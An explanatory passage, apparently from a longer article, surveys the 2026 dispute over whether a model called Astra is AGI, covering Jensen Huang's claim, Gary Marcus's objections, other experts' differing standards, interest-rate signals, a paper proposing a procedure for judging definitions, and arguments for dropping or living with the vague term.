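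Huang gave no definition of AGI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that in March he had defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he called the milestone senseless on a later earnings call and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which describes narrow AI. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang promised in his post that another 400,000 Nvidia chips were about to come online. The post therefore adds little evidence to Astra's test results, though none of this makes the claim false.

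Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed to ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

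Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He points out that Marcus helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which asks for the abilities of a well-educated adult, whereas several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. But the list comes from a bet that Marcus and Brundage made in December 2024, ten months before that definition appeared, which counts against the claim that Marcus raised the standard afterwards. Forrester is right that the tasks demand more than the definition does, since very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus also has a more general objection that does not depend on the list. Before Astra, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people confuse success at individual, often well-known tasks with intelligence as a whole.

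The other well-known replies used different standards again:

| Person | Has AGI arrived? | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Yes, by 2023 | Language models do things nobody directly trained them to do |
| Greg Brockman | Yes, in his personal view | Learning from users and adapting to them, though he set no threshold |
| Jensen Huang | Yes, with Astra | No stated definition |
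| Gary Marcus | No | Ten varied tasks, some at an expert level |
| Ben Goertzel | Astra still lacks something | A creative spark, beyond doing his own work faster |
| Joscha Bach | No | Learning and reasoning better than people after reading far less |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Doubtful | Matching all human cognitive abilities, including those of an eight-year-old |

People had a similar argument in 2023, after Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

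Two of the sceptical arguments do not show that Astra falls short of AGI. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Without one, though, nobody can establish that it is not AGI either. Huxiu argues that the controversy shows AGI has not arrived, because a machine that had really reached it would end the argument. That would follow only if everyone judged AGI by the same standard. For example, a much better Astra would still not satisfy Bach if it had to read the whole internet first.

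### Asking the market

Share prices respond to too many things to settle whether a level has been reached, although investors might seem more neutral judges because they lose money when they are wrong. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in Nvidia fell 2 percent, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 percent. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be a clearer signal. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so a widespread belief in 10 percent growth would push them to near 10 percent.

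Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little to the rise. He also cites research by two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that long-term government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. He takes this as a sign that investors have tended to be disappointed.

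This test measures expected growth, not generality. A narrow program that designed a very cheap source of energy could raise interest rates sharply. Investors can also be wrong, and bond prices reflect many worries unrelated to AI.

### Fixing a procedure first

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes agreeing on how to judge definitions before judging machines. Short definitions don't specify which people, tasks and conditions they refer to, so Aguilera Briones would score each definition on five criteria and then examine who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change it.

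To try this out, he took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He sorted definitions by what they count as an achievement:

| What the definition counts | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of capability, such as DeepMind's | No |
| A profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
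| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is not worth defining | Declines to answer |

The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some answers may have changed. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would at least be a reason to reconsider the answer about learning new skills. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that others need to apply the method before it counts as validated.

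His questions about authority are useful even without the scores. In the case of Huang's post, nobody wrote a definition, Nvidia gains from a yes, and Huang was the only certifier. The OpenAI–Microsoft panel does much better because independent experts would have checked the claim. But the two companies had agreed the definition, both had a financial stake in the verdict, and both could revise the process, which they did in April 2026. A public procedure would need a body that the interested parties could not dissolve, and that body would still have to choose among definitions that lead to opposite verdicts.

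### Dropping the term

Other critics would stop treating AGI as something to aim for or wait for. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement about goals and makes choices about values look technical. It recommends that researchers pursue multiple, more specific goals and include more people in choosing them.

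In *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) expect the arrival of AGI to bring no sharp break, unlike the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They reason that AGI's economic effects depend on how quickly organisations adopt it, and adoption can take decades. A declaration that AGI had been reached would therefore give a government or business nothing definite to act on.

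The launch of Astra supports them. Calling it AGI triggered no rule and ended no contract, but its ability to attack computer systems affected its release. Fried reported that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that Astra might reach the "critical" level of the company's cybersecurity scale. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then limited the strongest of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The scale raises the same questions about authority, because OpenAI wrote it and applied it to its own product, but outsiders can at least test whether a model breaks into a system.

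However, specific thresholds can miss the effects of breadth. A machine might do most office jobs moderately well without reaching a dangerous level in any one field. People who plan schools, pensions or taxes would want to discuss such a machine in advance, and they would soon need a term for it.

### Living with a vague boundary

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the term AGI to "the San Francisco Bay Area" as a driving destination. A driver leaving New York can head for the Bay Area for days, even though nobody can say exactly where it begins, but needs an address near the end of the trip. On this view, AGI was a good term in 2005, and it is unsurprising that people started arguing about its boundary when machines came close to it.

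The comparison fits Brockman's remark that the threshold might lie at the previous model, Astra or the next one. It fits less well where people disagree about the goal, because larger models trained on more text might not bring anyone closer to the machine Bach wants. Aguilera Briones makes the same point about the definitions from DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet, which he thinks measure three different quantities.

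Irving's account still suits ordinary conversation best, because people can ask each other what they mean. A contract or law can't rely on that, because the parties may want different answers by the time the question comes up. It would do better to name a date, or an ability that somebody outside the company can test.
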